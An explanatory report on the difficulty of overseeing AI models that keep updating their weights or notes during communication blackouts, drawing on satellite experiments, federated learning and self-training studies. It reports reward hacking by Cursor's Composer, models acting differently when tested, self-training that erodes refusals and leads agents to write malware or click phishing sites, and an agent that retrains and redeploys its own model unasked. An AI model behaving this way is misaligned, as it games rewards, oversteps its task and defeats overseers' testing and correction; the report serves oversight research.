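# Overseeing AI models that keep updating themselves while disconnected from their developers

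## Why a model that trains out of contact is hard to oversee

Most AI models stop learning before anyone uses them. The developer trains a model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, so customers run the same model that was tested. Some models can keep training after release on data they receive in use. If such a model works somewhere its developer cannot reach, the developer eventually gets back an untested model, without knowing how much it has changed and with nobody having monitored what it learned from.

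Suppose a company sends out 50 survey vehicles, each carrying the same language model to plan routes and interpret instrument readings. The company has no contact with them for 60 days, and every night each vehicle trains its copy on what it recorded that day. The vehicles produce 50 × 60 = 3,000 new versions, all untested. When the vehicles return, the company can examine only the final 50 versions unless the vehicles saved the earlier ones, even though each of the other 2,950 guided a vehicle for a day.

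The 60 days in this invented case are a *blackout*, a period in which the developer cannot observe a model or send it anything. The model the company tested and released is the *approved version*, and the 50 vehicles that started from it are a *fleet*. Each night's training is a *local update*, and *drift* is any resulting departure from the approved version's behaviour.

### What a test result describes

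A language model consists of many units joined by connections. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the outputs become useful, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse dangerous requests. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

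Testers evaluate one checkpoint of a model. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the researcher Fazl Barez describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that freezing matters more than people notice. A testing institute receives model M, tests it and writes a report. The report is useful because people then use the same model until the developer makes a new version and the institute tests again. If the weights keep changing during use, people end up using M′ and then M″, while the report still describes M.

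According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main drawback of learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released checkpoint comes with benchmark results, a red-team review (in which people try to make the model misbehave), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. All of these apply to one particular set of model weights.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them. Users object to its refusals, often for honest reasons, and it refuses less because its training rewards user satisfaction. It may also learn to respond more cautiously to anything that resembles a test. If so, repeating the original tests would show only how it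 behaves when tested. All these changes happen without anyone attacking CodeBot. The post's scenarios are thought experiments, and it gives no measurements of how quickly such changes happen.

Facchini (2026) measured a milder case in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asking commercial language models to decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The audit was repeated over 13 months with 248,400 queries. Of the four models audited in September 2025, the providers had retired two a year later and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth was still available under its old name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different: its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. An outsider cannot tell whether that model's weights changed, since a provider can also alter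 filters or default settings. Facchini concludes that an audit result applies to a model at a particular date, and that a change to the model, rather than a fixed schedule, should trigger a new audit. The survey company knows exactly when its models change, but under Facchini's rule it would have to carry out 3,000 audits.

### What happens to the weights

Every local update starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) sets this out for a model that learns 20 facts one after another. In symbols,

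θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + Δᵢ

where θ stands for all the weights and Δᵢ for the change that training on the i-th fact produces. On a survey vehicle, i counts the nights and θ₀ is the approved version. An update that would do no harm to the approved version may have a different effect on night 40, because 39 others have already altered what it acts on. Testing the training method once, on the original model, therefore settles little.

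The best-known hazard of repeated training is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities or habits when it trains on something new. This happens because new training changes the same weights that store the old knowledge. Those weights also store the model's refusals, without any separate protection, so new training can weaken them too.

One partial remedy is an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that the device trains while the original weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. To adapt a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, which is 16 million numbers, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, for example 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, so training changes only 64,000 numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model. While it is in place, however, it can change behaviour a great deal. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), successive LoRA training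 on specialised subjects lowered the chat model Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score by 47.8 points.

A small change in the weights can thus be a large change in behaviour, and developers need a measure of the second. A common choice is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's on the same input. With P for the approved version and Q for the updated one,

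KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs x. Suppose only two outputs are possible. The approved version refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1; after some nights of training the figures are 0.6 and 0.4. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Two identical models score zero. The order matters as well: with P and Q exchanged, the same pair gives 0.31.

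In practice a developer averages the divergence over a *reference set*, a fixed collection of inputs put to both models, and the average can hide a large change on a single input. If the refusal rate drops from 90 to 87 per cent on each of 1,000 reference questions, the average divergence is about 0.004. The average is also between 0.004 and 0.005 if the model goes from refusing 99 per cent of the time to complying 99 per cent of the time on one question, while its answers to the other 999 stay exactly the same. A developer relying on a limit on average divergence would therefore treat the two models alike.

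### Notes are easier to inspect than weights

Much of what looks like learning in current products does not change the model's weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning within a single session, learning through an external store that lasts between sessions, and learning through changed parameters such as weights. A chat assistant that remembers a user's name relies on the external store, looking the name up in a database much as it would consult an attached file.

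A survey vehicle could also learn this way, by writing down that a certain slope is impassable and reading the note before it plans a route. Pacchiardi and colleagues count all three mechanisms as continual learning, because the released system learns from experience while in use, and they think it plausible that safety behaviour can erode under any of them. Notes can mislead a model, but an engineer can read and delete them. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights without affecting anything else, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post. This is a strong reason for a developer who has the choice to let a disconnected model learn only by keeping notes.

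### What a blackout takes away

A developer can manage frequent weight changes if it stays involved in the updates. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release new weights as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the reactions into a training signal, updates the weights on its own servers, tests the result and releases it only if nothing important has got worse.

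Composer still developed bad habits. The training at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because code it hadn't written earned no penalty. Cursor's staff caught the second habit through monitoring and changed the reward, but on a disconnected survey vehicle the same habit could have grown for 60 nights.

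*Federated learning* also depends on contact. Devices learn from their own data and send weight changes, rather than the data, to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. The server can inspect or reject a contribution before it reaches other devices. During a blackout, the server receives no changes to inspect, and the copies diverge because they have no common version to return to.

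*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control", meaning measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, from "oversight", which mostly means review and repair afterwards. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. A blackout rules out the person, so the developer has only the limits it set before departure and the review it can carry out on return. The paper warns that preset limits fail when the surroundings change in ways the designers did not foresee, and developers usually let a model keep learning because its surroundings will be unfamiliar.

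*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that a fixed model is not a safe alternative to one that keeps training, because the world changes and a fixed model either gets worse or needs people to step in. The argument is stronger in a blackout, when nobody can step in. But an untested update is also a risk, so a developer has to compare the two risks for the mission at hand. Over 60 days in well-mapped terrain, the fixed model would probably be safer.

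### How things stand in December 2026

No leading developer appears to offer a general-purpose model whose weights change while a customer uses it. Early in 2026 Lawfare reported that continual learning was not yet part of frontier models, and in May Pacchiardi and colleagues still described changes to weights after release as a research topic. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from about September, says that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one. Cursor's commercial five-hour cycle is similar, but the developer does the training and tests each version before release.

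Researchers and start-ups are working on models that keep learning, however. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion parameters adjusts its own weights. The test was to repair a deliberately damaged version of the model. The start-up Oak Lab, co-founded by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton, wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Another start-up, Engram, is working on putting a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights (Sequoia Capital, *Memory and Continual Learning*). In August, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) reported rumours of a first model from Safe Superintelligence, the company of the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and an unverified claim that a smaller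 laboratory had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

None of this shows that a model can learn in service for months without losing something else. In January, Barez thought continual learning at scale was still fairly far off for frontier models. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that it may come sooner, and that much alignment research assumes frozen weights. Whichever is right, the survey company could already download a model's weights and train an adapter on its own hardware.

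### Limit, record, check, restore

Nobody could test every version. At one day each, 3,000 versions would take more than eight years, and testers could not reach them during the blackout anyway. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing after each step is infeasible for systems that learn often and separately for each user. They propose long simulated deployments before release, with pauses for testing, and monitors trained on these runs to forecast where a model is heading. They see two obstacles: tiny differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, and a model might have several stable end states, only some of which the simulations reach. Simulations cannot rule out the first problem, however many are run, though a single pair of diverging runs would prove that it exists.

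The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post lists four possible responses and calls none of them fully developed:

- bounds on drift, with a new evaluation when a model moves too far from its tested state;
- detailed logs of what a model learned;
- a separation between stable components that hold the safety behaviour and others that learn;
- continuous certification, with regulators watching in real time.

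The last is impossible in a blackout, but the others can be adapted into four tasks for the survey fleet. The company must *limit* what a local update can do, through rules that the vehicle itself enforces. It must *record* what each model trained on and how its weights changed, in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. If a vehicle causes damage on day 44, the fault may lie in the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two, and only a record can help the company tell which. When the vehicles return, the company must *check* each model before trusting it again (a *reconnection check*). It must also be able to *restore* an earlier checkpoint (*rollback*), ideally without losing everything useful that the fleet learned.

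There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works for language models that are out of contact for long periods. The closest field experience comes from satellites and drones that train models on board. The closest experiments with language models, including those in which self-training weakened refusals, took place in laboratories where researchers could pause training and inspect the model at any time.

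## Deployed systems that learn away from their makers

Engineers have trained neural networks aboard several small satellites. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (Izzo, Meoni and colleagues, 2022) notes that a satellite often has only a few minutes a day to communicate with the ground, depending on its orbit and the number of ground stations. The gaps between contacts are far shorter than the survey fleet's 60 days, and most of the models are tiny compared with a language model. The developers still had to decide what data the satellite could train on, who would accept the new weights, and what to fall back on if the new weights performed badly.

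The usual reason for training on board is that the radio link can carry too little data. SpIRIT, a satellite run by the University of Melbourne, could send down about one megabyte a day, shared among several instruments. A full-size photograph took up six or seven megabytes, so sending one would have used the whole allowance for about a week.

### Training a Moon finder in orbit

The most detailed account is *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026), from the California Institute of Technology and the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation. It describes a CubeSat (a small satellite of standard dimensions) about the size of a shoebox, which circled the Earth every 94 minutes. The satellite carried a heat-sensitive camera and an Nvidia graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip on which most neural networks train. In about a year the team ran 12 experiments on it,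 three of which trained a network to mark the pixels in an image that show the Moon.

The team had trained the network on the ground to imitate a larger vision model on about 14 million ordinary pictures, so that it would need few examples in space. The satellite then photographed the Moon, the team labelled the images on Earth, and the satellite trained on those labels. The team chose 40 images and held back ten for checking. Sixty passes through the other 30 took about 13 minutes. The network's score, which is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover, exceeded 0.9 out of a possible 1. This confirms that the training worked, but with so few images held back, it gives little evidence of how the network would handle unusual views.

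The labels came to 172 kilobytes, while a new set of weights would have taken 6.5 megabytes, nearly 40 times as much. Using labels also helped oversight, because people knew exactly what the network was training on. They decided when it trained and which weights later experiments used. It trained on 8 August 2025, but the team did not let the trained network steer the satellite until 25 November.

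The network was supposed to find the Moon in live images so that the satellite could turn towards it, but the code crashed in the first attempt, and the filter that smoothed the Moon's position failed in the second. On 9 January 2026 the pointing error averaged 580 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. By 26 January it had fallen to 7.4 pixels. All the January runs used the same weights, from a training session in December, so the improvement must have come from the software around the network. The team had found that a setting made the satellite turn twice as far as it should, and that the camera software was supplying old frames.

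Engineers found these faults by studying recordings between runs. Nobody could have done that for a survey vehicle in a communications blackout, and one that trained every night on its own journeys would have learned from journeys the faults had distorted.

The CubeSat could return to an earlier state in several ways. Its flight computer started from a read-only "golden image" of the basic software and returned to that image at the next start if an update failed. At launch, the team saved a snapshot of all files on the separate computer that ran the network, and a small controller chip could restore that snapshot. The file system, ZFS, stored checksums with the data to detect accidental changes. It also kept two copies of critical system files, so it could repair one from the other. Full checks after six and twelve months found no errors, though the drive had run for only about 45 hours in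 the year.

These protections guard against radiation and power cuts but not against bad training, because the file system treats weights learned from wrong labels as valid data. Restoring the launch snapshot would remove those weights, but presumably also every useful later update, unless the team had stored copies elsewhere.

When the team ran the training on duplicate hardware on the ground, the computer lost power after about 30 seconds. An earlier stress test had used more power on average but had not reproduced the short spikes of real training. The team fixed this by switching the computer from its 20-watt to its 15-watt mode. A developer preparing a device for a blackout should therefore test the training itself on the actual hardware, because a heavy stand-in workload may not reveal the fault.

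### Where the labels come from

The CubeSat team had to download images before it could label them. SpIRIT's operators avoided most of that downloading, as Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*. Before launch, the operators had trained a network to detect cloudy photographs, using 76,800 image tiles from another satellite programme. But it recognised fewer than a fifth of the cloudy scenes in a set of 128 images from SpIRIT's own camera.

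The satellite sent down the time, location and network output for each photograph. The team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that location in historical weather data. If cloud cover was roughly the same across the points, they used it as the label, and if it varied widely, a person labeled the image from a thumbnail. This gave 101 labels from weather data and 27 from people. The team then picked the ten images where the network's output differed most from the weather data, and sent only those ten labels up to the satellite.

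The satellite could update only the network's last layer, in five passes through ten images. Undoing the update would have required only the old last layer, since the rest of the network stayed fixed.

The team measured the effect by comparing the old and new networks on the same photographs, so that differences between scenes would not be mistaken for improvement. It planned to do this for 118 images, but the spacecraft failed after sending back results for 20. The old network classified 2 of those correctly, and the new one 19. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because 17 of the 20 scenes were cloudy, so a network that always answered "cloudy" would have scored 17. Most of the labels in this test also came from weather data rather than from people looking at the images.

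After training on ten images of clear sky, the network classified 18 of the 20 test images as cloudy, up from three before the update. One would expect such training to have the opposite effect, and Joukhadar and colleagues offer no explanation. Anyone who had seen only the list of training images would probably have guessed wrong about what the update did, so a complete record of training data cannot replace a test of the resulting model. When the satellite failed, the team could report a result only because some of the test outputs had already reached the ground. A developer who leaves all the checks until the end of a mission may receive no results.

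An earlier experiment used labels that people had prepared before training began. *Fast Model Inference and Training On-Board of Satellites* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023) describes training a cloud detector on ION SCV004, a D-Orbit satellite. A larger, frozen network reduced each image tile to 128 numbers. The satellite trained only a tiny classifier on top, with 129 adjustable numbers, one for each input and one constant. It used 1,305 labelled tiles, and each pass took less than a tenth of a second. The classifier found 94.6 per cent of the cloudy tiles in the test data, though the team was mainly interested in speed.

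Růžička and colleagues also consider how a satellite might get reliable labels in orbit. Its instrument could carry samples with known properties, it could observe a place where the correct label is known, or a better-equipped satellite could send it labels. All three methods depend on a trustworthy outside reference, which is easier to find for detecting clouds than for judging a language model's advice.

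The European Space Agency's OPS-SAT, a flying laboratory launched in 2019, could train models without labels from people. Its OrbitAI experiment trained fault-detection models in flight to recognise when the camera's lens needed protection from sunlight. According to Labrèche, in *OPS-SAT OrbitAI*, one model reached 89 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two possible answers. In *On-Board Software as a Service for Machine Learning*, Guzman, Labrèche and colleagues (2022) later repeated the experiment on the ground, with a fixed rule that set the label to 1 if a sensor reading was below 1.0472 and to 0 otherwise. If the reading is an angle in radians, that threshold is 60 degrees.

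A device can apply such a rule throughout a blackout, and the developer can check the rule in advance. But a model that learns from the rule mostly learns to reproduce it. The survey company could write a similar rule for whether a vehicle got stuck, but it would have trouble writing one for whether the language model had interpreted an unfamiliar instrument reading correctly.

### A controller meant to learn by itself

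Airbus planned a system closer to the survey fleet. Its HOPAS software was meant to control which way OPS-SAT pointed and to improve through reinforcement learning, using a reward for accurate pointing and no labels. Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware*, trace the idea to a problem on the Solar Orbiter spacecraft in 2020, when friction in its reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft) disturbed its pointing. In a simulation of that problem, HOPAS pointed the spacecraft almost ten times as accurately as a controller that engineers had retuned by hand.

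HOPAS keeps a conventional controller running and lets a neural network adjust the controller's commands. It needs the controller because the network's actions are random at first. HOPAS needed about a day of learning, but OPS-SAT limited experiments to four hours, so the software saved the network's weights and its progress to a file and resumed in the next session. When a sensor reading failed to arrive, the software gave no reward for that step and excluded the step from the average score, because a faulty connection could otherwise have changed what the network learned.

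The plan was to freeze the network after the learning phase and compare it with the conventional controller alone. This worked in simulation, with small gains. In orbit, simpler problems stalled the project. The software expected a new reading every half second, but some readings took more than 13 seconds, and in one three-hour test the connection to the sensors failed for the whole last hour. Another test showed that some commands had the wrong sign. *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (Croes, Lachevre and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team had already lost a summer to file corruption on the satellite, and that by December 2022 the learning campaign was no longer part of the project. In 2023 the learning software had still not run in orbit. OPS-SAT completed its last orbit in May 2024, according to Mission Control, a Canadian company that had run its own software on it.

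So the design that relied least on people had produced no evidence from orbit by then. The successful experiments all got their labels from people, outside data or a fixed rule.

### Language models in orbit

In 2022 Izzo and colleagues knew of no mission that had trained a large model from start to finish on board a spacecraft. Lupu and colleagues note that in late 2025 the start-up Starcloud trained a small language model in orbit on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. Language models need no separate labels because they learn by predicting the next piece of existing text. Starcloud used the works of Shakespeare, which were unrelated to what the satellite encountered. The experiment showed that the hardware could train a language model in space, but it did not test what happens when a model learns from its own experience there.

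Larger general-purpose models have since gone into orbit too, with fixed weights. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a satellite used Google's Gemma 3 to describe new images of the Earth and answer its operators' questions. The team had not fine-tuned the model for the satellite's camera. By November, a satellite from Google's Suncatcher project had run the newer Gemma 4 and sent back a haiku (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Starcloud plans to put a computing payload into lunar orbit in 2028 (Boyle, 2026, *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit*).

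The parts for a self-updating language model in space therefore exist, though these flights did not combine them. Operators gave Gemma 3 new tasks in plain English, without changing its weights. Many missions may need no other kind of adaptation.

### What spacecraft do when no command arrives

Spacecraft had to survive periods without contact from the ground long before anyone trained networks on them. Engineers write tables that pair each detectable fault with a response. The most drastic common response is *safe mode*, in which the spacecraft shuts down everything it does not need and waits for instructions. The CubeSat could enter safe mode because of a low battery voltage or an extreme temperature. It then switched off its experiments, including the computer that ran the network, and stopped carrying out its schedule.

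The CubeSat also had a *watchdog*, a circuit that restarted the flight computer unless the software sent it a signal at least every ten seconds. The lowest-priority task sent this signal, so the signal stopped if higher-priority tasks got stuck and took up all the processor's time. A separate limit usually kept the experimental computer from running for more than an hour at a time.

A spacecraft's *command-loss timer* restarts whenever a valid command arrives from the ground. If it runs out, the onboard computer treats the silence as a fault and starts a preset routine, such as switching to a backup receiver or turning the antenna towards the Earth. These routines carry their own risks. In 1978 controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week, so its timer ran out and the probe switched to a backup receiver that turned out to be faulty.

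A survey vehicle could have a similar timer for learning. For instance, it might stop training and keep its current weights after 10 days without contact, then reload the approved version after 20. The company expects a 60-day blackout, so the timer would limit how far the model can change unseen, not indicate that something was wrong. The drawback is that the vehicle would stop adapting just when it had travelled furthest into unfamiliar terrain.

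Safe mode is harder to copy, because a satellite can usually switch off its experiments and stay in orbit, but a vehicle halfway up a slope may have no harmless way to stop. It is also harder to trigger. Engineers know which battery voltage is dangerous, and a sensor can measure it, but no sensor measures whether a model has become less cautious. *Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) adds that the usual fault tables respond only after something has gone wrong. The paper proposes software, so far built only in simulation, that checks an AI system's commands before the spacecraft carries them out. This would catch dangerous commands but would not show whether the model had changed.

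### Drones that would pool what they learn

Armed forces have a strong reason to want models that learn while communications are down, because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Researchers and vendors describe schemes based on federated learning, in which the drones exchange weight changes when they reconnect. This uses less bandwidth than exchanging video.

Vendors' claims that their drones "learn" need careful reading. Drones in Ukraine can already follow a target after jamming breaks the link, but they use recognition models that were trained beforehand and have fixed weights. Manufacturers can also collect footage, retrain a model at a base and test the new version before sending it out. Training on the drone during a mission still appears to be limited to research and promises. A buyer should ask whether any weights change in the air and who tests the combined model before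 the drones use it.

Chabra (2026) proposes a more detailed civilian version called OrbitalBrain, in which satellites train on their own images, exchange data and combine models. In the evaluation, it reached a given accuracy 1.5 to 12.4 times as fast as the ground-based and federated methods it was compared with. However, OrbitalBrain depends on limited but predictable power and bandwidth. A satellite's operator can calculate the next contact from its orbit, but the crew of a jammed drone cannot know when the link will return.

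An enemy can also influence what a drone sees. If decoys teach one drone to ignore a certain kind of vehicle, combining the models could pass the error on to drones that never encountered a decoy. The fleet would then need to test the combined model before using it, but a short break in the jamming leaves little time for testing. The Pentagon has a rule on retesting autonomous weapons that change through learning.

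### Phone keyboards

The largest deployed case is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, where Google began testing federated learning in 2017. The keyboard suggests the next word, and the word the user types serves as the label, so nobody has to read and label the text. A phone trains the model when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. It then sends its weight change to Google, which averages the changes from many phones.

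Phones contact Google's servers soon after training, and a phone that stays offline misses a round. More important for oversight, each phone's weights only contribute to the next version of the model. Google can test the averaged model before sending it out, and if it performs badly, the previous version is still on the servers.

The survey company could use the same separation even while out of contact with its vehicles. Each vehicle would drive with the approved version and, at night, train a second copy that had no influence on its route. After 60 days, the company could examine the trained copies before any of them guided a vehicle. It would lose the benefit of learning during the blackout, but it would no longer have 2,950 untested versions making decisions in the field. That tradeoff seems worthwhile where the terrain is unlikely to differ much from what the approved version was trained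 on.

### A cloud detector has nothing to refuse

Much of the engineering would also work for a fleet of language models. The company could keep an unmodified copy of the original model on board, limit each training session, have the models send back test results whenever a link is available, and compare how the old and new weights respond to identical inputs.

The satellites' record is much less reassuring about the learning itself. The experiment on ION changed 129 numbers, and the one on SpIRIT changed a single layer once. The Moon finder trained in three sessions, on images that people had chosen and labelled. None of this resembles training for 60 consecutive nights on whatever a vehicle records.

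Each of these models also had one narrow job with a checkable answer. If a cloud detector gets worse, weather data can reveal it. Gboard's model predicts words, as a chatbot does, but it only offers suggestions and has no refusals that an update could weaken. A general language model can change in ways that its daily work never reveals. One that plans a vehicle's routes might become more willing to help with a dangerous request while still planning as well as before, and the vehicle's log would then contain only successful journeys.

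## Experiments on models that train themselves repeatedly

Several research groups have studied whether models that repeatedly train themselves stop refusing requests they once refused. Each model trained on tasks it had generated, and the researchers tested its refusals before, after and sometimes during training. The researchers never lost contact with the models but did not correct them between updates, just as developers could not correct a model during a blackout.

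### Two hundred steps of self-training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *misevolution* for harmful changes that a system brings about through its own learning, without an attacker and without anyone choosing harmful training data. Most of its evidence about changes to model weights comes from Absolute-Zero, a form of reinforcement learning in which one model both sets and solves coding problems, with none supplied by people. The model earns more reward for setting problems it can learn from, and it also earns a reward for correct answers, which a program checks by running the code.

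The team compared four models that Absolute-Zero's developers had published, each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a safe answer before and after self-training. For RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software, it gives the percentage that the model refused.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
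|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell after self-training. Some of the drops were small. The first model's HarmBench score fell by 18 answers out of 400, which could be chance, but the same model also gave about 1,300 more unsafe answers on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 malware requests before self-training and only one afterwards.

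To see how the loss of safety developed, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two smaller models and repeated the HarmBench test every ten steps. The safety scores fell gradually over the whole run, and no single update caused the decline. On a 400-question test, a five-point fall spread evenly over 200 steps would amount to one answer every ten steps. A vehicle that compared each night's model only with the previous night's could therefore miss a steady decline, so it has to compare each new model with the approved version.

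The problems the models set themselves contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues tried to repair the smaller general model afterwards with some extra safety training. Its HarmBench score rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original 64.0.

These starting models were poorly suited to testing refusals because, in most of the tests, they gave unsafe answers to a quarter or more of the requests before any self-training. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three small chat models that had much stronger refusals, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and trained them for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero and a second self-training method. The models initially refused 96 to 99 per cent of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at about 70 to 75 per cent.

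*SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without changing their weights, raises a different objection to the misevolution study: comparing scores before and after does not trace any particular failure to something the agent learned, and chance or other causes may play a part. Chance is unlikely to explain why every model's scores fell on every test. But each published model came from a single training run, and another run might have produced a larger or smaller drop.

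### The agent that stopped avoiding phishing sites

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. As it trains, a second program sets it increasingly hard tasks matched to its current ability. After this training, SEAgent became more likely to click on phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The share of phishing-site cases that ended in an unsafe action rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, and the share across all ten kinds of test rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent.

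The team used only 140 cases, about 14 of each kind, so the figure for phishing sites could easily have come out 20 points higher or lower. In one category, cases involving CAPTCHA puzzles, unsafe actions fell instead of rising, from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. The recorded sessions make the overall result more convincing. In one, a user asked the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, while the trained one opened the editing software and began the task.

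The phishing result is the closest of these to the survey fleet's situation because the danger came from the surroundings rather than a user's request. A vehicle in the wilderness gets few harmful requests but has to notice hazards every day. Training that rewards finished journeys could make it take more risks in the same way.

### Refusals lost without any change of weights

A model can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when it keeps notes instead of updating its weights. Shao and colleagues built a coding agent, SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights. The agent worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and summarised its attempts as strategies for later use. Without these notes, the model refused 159 of the 160 RedCode-Gen requests (99.4 per cent). With the notes added to its instructions, it refused 87 (54.4 per cent), and the share of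 requests for which it wrote working malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Restoring the approved weights would not undo this, because the weights never changed. The survey company would also have to delete the notes or go back to an earlier set. Reading the notes first might not help much, since advice on fixing software can look harmless and still make a model less likely to refuse. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat its notes as "for reference only" and to decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9 per cent, which recovered part of the loss.

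Notes can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent's safety stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. An engineer could find and delete the log entry recording this, but the slow decline in Absolute-Zero leaves no such entry.

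### An agent that retrained itself unasked

A model may also start training without anyone having planned it. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published by the security company Irregular in September 2026, describes a system that used two copies of one downloadable model. One copy powered an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented. The other powered a coding agent that maintained the application. The model had not been trained on kelp, and the application answered none of the test queries correctly.

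Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong results and asked it to fix the problem. The request did not mention training, but the agent had access to the model's weights, training software and the system for installing new versions. The agent traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. From then on, the application and new copies of the agent ran on the changed model.

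Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files hinted at it, though they sometimes failed to complete the update.

The retraining had effects nobody had asked for. In one experiment, the new model memorized sensitive information from its training material and could repeat it without access to the source. In another, it no longer refused something it had earlier learned to refuse. These changes affected every application and agent that used the model.

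Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may change the model at all, and having someone evaluate and approve the result. Nobody can approve a change during a blackout, so the survey company would do better to deny the model that drives the vehicle permission to write to the weights. That model doesn't need it, because a separate process does the nightly training. If it had permission, a model told to correct its misreading of an instrument might retrain itself in the middle of the day, and the change would not appear in a log of the nightly updates.

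### Models that edit their own weights

In most training, an algorithm calculates how to change each weight to reduce errors. Jiajun Fan and colleagues removed that algorithm in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 its own graded answers to maths problems and a programming environment in which it could read and overwrite its weights. The model could test an edit by answering practice problems with and without it. In one version of the experiment, the surrounding software tested the final edit once on reserved problems, and the model then either submitted or withdrew the edit.

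In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8 per cent. The edit increased one setting by 0.5 across a large part of the network. Before the edit, the model often repeated a sentence until it reached the length limit. Fewer answers reached the limit afterwards, so the gain came at least partly from finishing more answers. Every session began with the original weights, so the experiment does not show what happens when edits accumulate.

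Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. The 4-billion-weight model also broke itself in its tests, but withdrew its edits at the end. A model small enough to run on a vehicle's computer may therefore evaluate its own edits poorly.

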